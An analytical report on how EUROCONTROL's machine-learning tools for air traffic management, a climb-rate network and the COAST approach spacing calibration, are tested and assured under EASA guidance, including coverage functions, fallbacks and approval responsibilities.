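A model that works in the training environment can still make bad predictions in service. The operational software might scale an input differently, for example, or use an outdated airline code. EASA therefore wants a separate check of the inference model.

EUROCONTROL trained the network in a cloud environment and packaged it as a software library for its flow management system. The library contains the model, the averages and spreads needed to scale the inputs, and the tables that turn categories such as airlines into numbers. It runs inside the same process as the trajectory calculation, because a request to a separate server would take too long.

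This arrangement is fast, but it limits what the fallback can do. EASA describes the surrounding process as mission-critical, and if it fails, the whole flow management system fails. Curtain can switch to BADA when the network returns an error or an implausible rate, but not if a fault in the library crashes the process they share or the network uses up the memory that both depend on. To address the problem of shared resources, the safety case requires load tests and monitoring.

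The library can also replace an invalid input with an acceptable value. This keeps the calculation going but could hide that a flight is outside the conditions the network was trained for. An unfamiliar aircraft type might then get a plausible rate that belongs to a different aircraft, and Curtain's checks might not reject it.

### The replay of three days

EASA's objective calls for evaluating the inference model on the test set. EUROCONTROL responded by replaying whole days of recorded traffic through its systems, once with the existing software and once with the network. This is in some ways a better test, because it measures the trajectories that people use.

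EASA printed the results without a unit. Gheorghe explains that they are deviations from the flown trajectory, measured in flight levels, which are steps of 100 feet.

| Day in 2020 | Inside the training period? | Average deviation, existing software | Average deviation, network | Improvement in average | Improvement in maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | Yes | 544,428 | 514,225 | 5.54% | 10.71% |
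| 10 August | Yes | 283,051 | 265,889 | 6.06% | 10.98% |
| 18 December | No | 285,194 | 272,071 | 4.60% | 8.48% |

The figures are presumably totals over all flights, since the error for a single aircraft couldn't be hundreds of thousands of flight levels. If so, with about 30,000 flights, the average error in February would have been around 1,800 feet per flight, and the network would have reduced it by about 100 feet. The largest error on each flight would have averaged nearly 11,000 feet and fallen by a little over 1,000 feet. By these rough estimates, the improvement appears modest, with most of the original error remaining.

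EUROCONTROL chose the February and August days because one was cold and the other hot, and temperature affects how altimeters measure height. But both days are inside the training period, and with a random split the network would have trained on about three quarters of their samples. Only the December day tests the network on a date it was not trained on. Gheorghe's table leaves that day out, and EASA's text still describes the results as covering two dates, so EUROCONTROL may have added the December day later.

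December shows the smallest improvement on both measures, as would be expected if the network had partly memorised its training data. Ordinary variation between days or unusual traffic during the pandemic could also explain it. Still, most of the gain remained in December, which is the best evidence in the example that the network generalises. A replay of several weeks after September 2020, with results for each aircraft type and airport, would have been much stronger evidence.

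### Robustness, load and unfinished verification

EASA states that the network's robustness "remains to be investigated", and mentions unknown airports and aircraft types as cases still to test. Such cases are to be expected, since airlines regularly introduce new aircraft. EUROCONTROL relied on the fallback to keep the service running, but the fallback helps only when Curtain detects that a prediction is wrong. Curtain can easily reject a climb rate of 20,000 feet per minute, but may miss one that is wrong by a third because it can look normal.

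The load requirement also does not obviously match the expected traffic. The system must handle up to 100 requests a second, but an estimated 300 million trajectories a day is about 3,500 a second, and each trajectory may need several predictions. Both figures could hold if the limit applies to each of several parallel processes, if one request can cover many predictions, or if most simulations do not use the network. EUROCONTROL does not explain the difference, so it is unclear what load the tests should have covered.

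The last step of the W, verifying the original requirements, was unfinished. Krastev left the column for evidence "to be completed" and planned to fill it in for a future software release, if the Network Manager decided to go ahead. Three years later, the corresponding passage in Issue 2 still contained no assurance, only a statement that the section "will provide the needed assurance".

Krastev specified how to monitor the system in service, by counting incorrect outputs and interruptions over 12 months and measuring how quickly staff restored correct service. This would reveal outright failures, but a gradual loss of accuracy as fleets and routes changed might go unreported. Catching it would require continually comparing predictions with flown trajectories.

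### Whether the network is in use

It seems unlikely that the network was in operational use when EASA published Issue 2. Krastev described the work as exploratory in 2021, and Gheorghe reported in 2024 that EUROCONTROL had suspended the project because others had higher priority. Parts of Issue 2 nevertheless read as though the network were already in operation. EASA writes that EUROCONTROL adapted Curtain, delivered the library to the flow management system and used the saved models in its "operational context".

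EASA refers readers to a full report for details, but according to Gheorghe that report was a draft available only inside EUROCONTROL. Neither EASA's announcement of the draft of Issue 3 nor the conference paper it presented in September 2026 mentions the example, and there is no public confirmation that EUROCONTROL has resumed the project.

Gheorghe first considered working on the same network, but found little room for improvement and tried to predict take-off weight instead. A better weight estimate could go into the existing performance calculation, which would leave much less learned software to assure. The best model came within about 2% of the filed weight on test flights at Amsterdam. But Gheorghe found that better weight estimates alone were not enough to improve trajectory predictions, and that the climb speeds airlines choose also needed study.

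## Spacing aircraft on approach when the data do not cover every case

The approach spacing tool uses a learned model for a pair of landing aircraft only if tests have already shown that the model is reliable enough for similar flights. In EUROCONTROL's climb and descent example, by contrast, the older method takes over only after the software detects a bad prediction. EUROCONTROL calls the approach spacing method COAST (Calibration of Optimised Approach Spacing Tool) and offers it as a service, training the models for each airport on that airport's traffic and weather records.

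### Separating by time instead of distance

Every aircraft leaves a wake of spinning air that can destabilize the aircraft behind it. Controllers therefore keep landing aircraft a minimum distance apart that depends on their types. Cappellazzo's *Runway Throughput Enhancement Solutions*, presented for EUROCONTROL, describes one scheme in which an Airbus A320 stays at least 5 nautical miles behind an A380 but only 2 behind a Boeing 757.

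A headwind slows aircraft over the ground, so they take longer to fly the same distance. In slides Llobet Lopez presented in 2021, flying 5.0 nautical miles takes 122 seconds in light wind and 141 seconds in a strong headwind. If every pair of aircraft were spaced 5.0 nautical miles apart, the strong headwind would reduce landings from about 29.5 to about 25.5 an hour.

Time-based separation keeps the 122 seconds and shortens the distance. At the slower speed, an aircraft covers about 4.3 nautical miles in 122 seconds (5.0 × 122 ÷ 141). The slides show 4.6, with no explanation for the difference. The higher figure may include a safety buffer, or the diagrams may assume different winds.

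Controllers cannot work out the spacing for every pair of aircraft, so the tool calculates it and shows it as the final target distance (FTD). The initial target distance (ITD) adds room because the leading aircraft slows down first. In Llobet Lopez's example, an A340 slows from 160 to 135 knots while the A319 behind is still flying at 160, so the gap closes by about 0.4 nautical miles a minute. EASA has published formulas and requirements for the FTD, but says similar requirements exist for the ITD.

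### How COAST calculates the distance

Machine learning models predict how the aircraft will fly and how large the buffers should be. Conventional software selects the aircraft pair and determines which mark to display.

The time-to-fly model predicts how long the following aircraft will take to reach the runway. *A Framework to Use Machine Learning and Provide Assurance* (De Petris, De Visscher and colleagues) describes it as a set of linear models, one for each of several distances from the runway. It is far simpler than the climb and descent network, and engineers can read its coefficients directly.

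The time-to-fly model predicts average behaviour, so a distance based on it alone would be too short for about half of flights. Separate buffer models add a margin, which they calculate by summing the outputs of many small decision trees. If designers accept an error rate of 2%, for example, the buffer model is designed to give a large enough margin 98% of the time. De Petris and colleagues recommend keeping the two kinds of model separate so engineers can check the average and the spread individually.

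To set the acceptable error rates, engineers look at how far apart in time aircraft are when controllers apply the distance minimum in light wind. They take three reference times from these data for each aircraft type: the median, the 10th percentile and the 1st percentile. In any wind, if the following aircraft is exactly on the FTD mark when the leader reaches the runway threshold:

- at most 50% of pairs may be below the median time
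- at most 10% may be below the 10th percentile time
- at most 1% may be below the 1st percentile time

By definition, 1% of pairs at the existing minimum already fall below the last limit's reference time in light wind, so the limit does not mean that 1% of landings are dangerous. Using three points prevents a model from keeping the right median while producing many more very short gaps. But the limits only count short gaps, so a gap one second below the reference time counts the same as one 20 seconds below it.

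COAST has four buffer models, one for each reference time and one for runway occupancy, which is how long the leader needs to clear the runway. For each of these constraints, the tool uses the time-to-fly prediction to convert the required time into a distance, and adds the buffer. EASA then gives two rules for combining the results:

Wake FTD = min(distance-based minimum, max(FTDp50, FTDp10, FTDp1))

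Displayed FTD = max(radar minimum, wake FTD, runway-occupancy FTD)

Here is an example with made-up values, in nautical miles, for a pair landing in a strong headwind:

| Constraint | Distance from predicted flying time | Buffer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median (p50) | 4.3 | 0.1 | 4.4 |
| 10th percentile (p10) | 4.1 | 0.2 | 4.3 |
| 1st percentile (p1) | 3.9 | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Runway occupancy | 2.4 | 0.4 | 2.8 |

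Suppose the distance-based minimum is 5.0 miles and the radar minimum is 3.0 miles. The largest of the three wake values is 4.5, which is below 5.0, so the wake FTD is 4.5. That is also larger than 3.0 and 2.8, so the controller sees a mark at 4.5 miles, half a mile less than the fixed distance.

The rules limit overestimates of the distance much better than underestimates. If the models overestimate it, the wake FTD cannot exceed 5.0, so the worst result is some lost capacity. But if they wrongly gave 3.4 for all three wake constraints, the mark would appear at 3.4. The radar minimum would not prevent this, because it protects against collision, not wake turbulence. The safety argument therefore depends heavily on knowing where the models are reliable.

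### Coverage functions and rare aircraft

EASA acknowledges that there are not enough data to prove the learned models safe for every combination of inputs. COAST therefore uses "coverage functions" to determine for which inputs the tool may use the models.

Engineers calculate the marks for recorded landings that they did not use for training, and count how often the spacing would have been below each reference time. They repeat this for each aircraft type, airline, runway and wind band, and for some combinations of wake category and headwind. A group is covered if both its measured error rate and the upper end of the confidence interval are within the limit, with a small tolerance on each. For everything else, the tool uses a conservative model without machine learning.

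Rare types tend to fail this test even if the model predicts them well. Suppose the test data contain n landings of one type with no errors, meaning that none is below the 1st percentile time. If the true error rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper bound on p of about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A hundred error-free landings would therefore show only that the rate is probably below 3%. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 error-free landings.

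Those 300 landings have to be separate from the training data. De Petris and colleagues recommend four independent data sets, but COAST currently uses three because data are limited. If the three were the same size, an aircraft type would need about 900 recorded landings, which would take two and a half years at one landing a day.

Even this is optimistic, because a model that works as designed will make some errors. Where the 1% limit determines the distance, the buffer model aims for an error rate of about 1%, so the upper end of the confidence interval will nearly always be above 1%, and whether a group passes depends on the tolerance. With a tolerance of one percentage point and an observed error rate of exactly 1%, a type would need roughly 600 test landings to pass. EASA does not publish the tolerance or the confidence level that EUROCONTROL uses, which together largely determine how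 strict the test is.

### What happens outside the covered cases

The conservative model uses the average airspeed for the aircraft type and headwind band, together with the expected wind. If the type is too rare for an average, it uses the worst behaviour seen in the same wake category. The buffers are set at high percentiles of the buffers found in the training data.

De Petris and colleagues write that this approach "guarantees that safety is preserved". That seems too strong, because high percentiles are also hard to estimate from few data. With 50 observations, for example, the 99th percentile is essentially the largest value observed. Another tool in their paper, which shortens wake separations based on measurements of the wakes, has a safer fallback because it returns to the ordinary distance minimum when it lacks similar data. COAST does this only in certain cases, such as when the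 following aircraft's type has no time-based minimum.

Another weakness is that the tool checks airline and aircraft type separately. De Petris and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes the two are independent, which is usually unrealistic. In their example, an airline's rare type performs so badly in the test that the whole airline fails. The tool then uses the conservative model even for the airline's common type, which is safe but wastes some capacity.

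The opposite case is more worrying. If one airline flies a common type unusually fast on approach, these flights may be too few to change the average much for either the airline or the type, so both could pass. The tool would then use the learned model for flights that the model gets wrong. Checking each combination of airline and type would help, but the groups would be smaller, so more would fail for lack of data.

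### Testing the whole calculation

EUROCONTROL also tests the finished marks in two ways. The first applies the three limits to another independent set of local landings, both overall and separately for particular wake categories, winds and common aircraft types. The separate checks are meant to catch rare cases that always fail but that a good overall average would hide.

The other method uses artificial inputs, including situations that may never have occurred at the airport. Engineers compare the marks with those from a simpler physics-based model that uses only aircraft type and wind. They expect COAST to give shorter distances in common situations and longer ones in rare situations. They also check that small changes in the training data don't change the results much.

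The required level of agreement between the two models is still undecided. Issue 2 requires the results to be statistically "in line", but a note in brackets adds that "the real criteria should be defined here". A good criterion is hard to write because COAST is only useful if it differs from the simpler model. Without one, though, EUROCONTROL has no pass mark for the situations that recorded data do not cover. A separate requirement to investigate and understand the largest differences only partly solves this problem.

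### Results so far

De Petris and colleagues report that a spacing tool calibrated with COAST can increase runway throughput at major airports by up to 5% at peak hours in light winds, and by more in strong winds, but they show no data for this. They developed and tested COAST and two related tools with data from three unnamed major European airports. They do not give the error rates they measured or the share of landings that the learned models covered. Without that share, it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from machine learning.

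There is more evidence for the display that the models would feed. SESAR JU's *Separation delivery tool increases capacity in the arrival stream* describes seven simulation exercises for airports in France, Denmark, Spain and Austria, which found the tool feasible and acceptable. Cappellazzo says that Heathrow, Gatwick and Amsterdam already use time-based separation, and that about nine other airports are interested or have plans. But he does not say that any of them uses COAST's learned models, and there is no public confirmation that any airport does.

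Each airport needs its own models, and Cramet (2024) wrote for EUROCONTROL in *AI for the Aviation Network* that retraining at each airport "remains a constraint".

### Who approves the tool

EUROCONTROL cannot approve the tool for use. Responsibility is divided among three organisations:

| Organisation | What it provides | Who has to accept it |
|---|---|---|
| EUROCONTROL | The models, the method for using them and a generic safety assessment | The organisation that builds them into equipment |
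| Design or production organisation | ATM equipment containing EUROCONTROL's software library | Depends on whether the equipment needs certification, a declaration or a statement of compliance |
| ANSP | A local safety assessment of the whole change | The local authority |

EUROCONTROL's generic assessment identifies three hazards: wake turbulence encounters, runway collisions and mid-air collisions. It sets nine safety criteria for them, with the general aim of being as safe as before. Most of the criteria compare the probability of an event per approach with the probability under today's distance-based operations. This is a reasonable measure of the risk to each flight, but the tool allows more landings per hour in strong winds, so the number of events per hour could still rise.

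Regulations (EU) 2023/1768 and 2023/1769 cover ATM equipment and the organisations that design or produce it. A tool that helps controllers separate aircraft would probably need certification, the most demanding of the three routes. EASA also expects the design or production organisation to provide the data recording, because EUROCONTROL's design includes none. De Petris and colleagues leave live monitoring out of their framework, so the equipment maker and the ANSP would have to make sure someone notices when the models become less accurate.

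The ANSP is ultimately responsible for getting approval. According to De Petris and colleagues, it also has to define the acceptable error rates and agree them with the authority. An ANSP with little machine learning expertise could find this difficult, since it would have to defend EUROCONTROL's choices about the tolerance and the coverage tests.

Retraining adds work for all three. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that its draft rules of November 2025 do not allow a model to keep learning in service, and that updates must go through a controlled change process. If an airline brought in a new aircraft type, the tool would have to rely on its fallback until a retrained model had passed that process.

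### The limit on assurance levels

EASA expects COAST to need SWAL 3, the second-lowest software assurance level, but the ANSP, the equipment maker and the local authority have to confirm this. Under Issue 2, EASA will not at first accept learned components at SWAL 1 or 2, so SWAL 3 is the most demanding level still open to machine learning. If a local assessment called for SWAL 2, perhaps because controllers at that airport had fewer ways to catch a wrong mark, the ANSP could not use the learned models under this policy.

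De Petris and colleagues call COAST "safety-critical", meaning that it needs a set error rate that holds evenly across different conditions. That definition is compatible with SWAL 3, though the term might suggest a higher level.

The draft rules seem to keep a limit. EASA told Halldale that the rules initially restrict how critical an AI system may be, but it did not specify a level in that statement or in its summary of the proposal.

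The draft of Issue 3 may add some flexibility. According to the blog summary *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a system shown to make operations safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower if an EASA board agreed. This would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, and there would be a minimum level. A reduction from SWAL 2 to SWAL 3 might make some tools eligible that the present limit excludes, but the summary does not specify whether EASA would allow that or whether the limit itself has changed. Issue 2 remains the latest finished guidance on the point.

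### Preparing research projects for approval

EUROCONTROL published COAST in April 2021, eight months before EASA's first concept paper, so it had to fit EASA's objectives to a method that already existed. HUCAN, a project in the SESAR research programme, has tried to help later projects avoid this. In *HUCAN*, Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues describe how the project compared EASA's guidance for Levels 1 and 2 with the handbook that SESAR projects follow to find gaps between them. The project used the results to write preliminary guidelines for addressing the gaps at each stage of research.

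Lanzi and colleagues think much of the problem is timing. Project teams often bring a technology close to maturity before they talk to a regulator, and may then have to redo work. An early project might concentrate on data quality and explainability, for example, and no formal mechanism ensures that someone deals with robustness later. HUCAN proposes assessing the design repeatedly as it matures, each time covering safety, human factors, liability and several other areas.

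HUCAN also offers a toolbox of 15 assessment methods, from hazard studies to simulations with controllers. None is for learning assurance, because the project decided that others had already developed enough methods for it. A team that, like COAST, has too few recorded landings by rare aircraft would have to look elsewhere for help.
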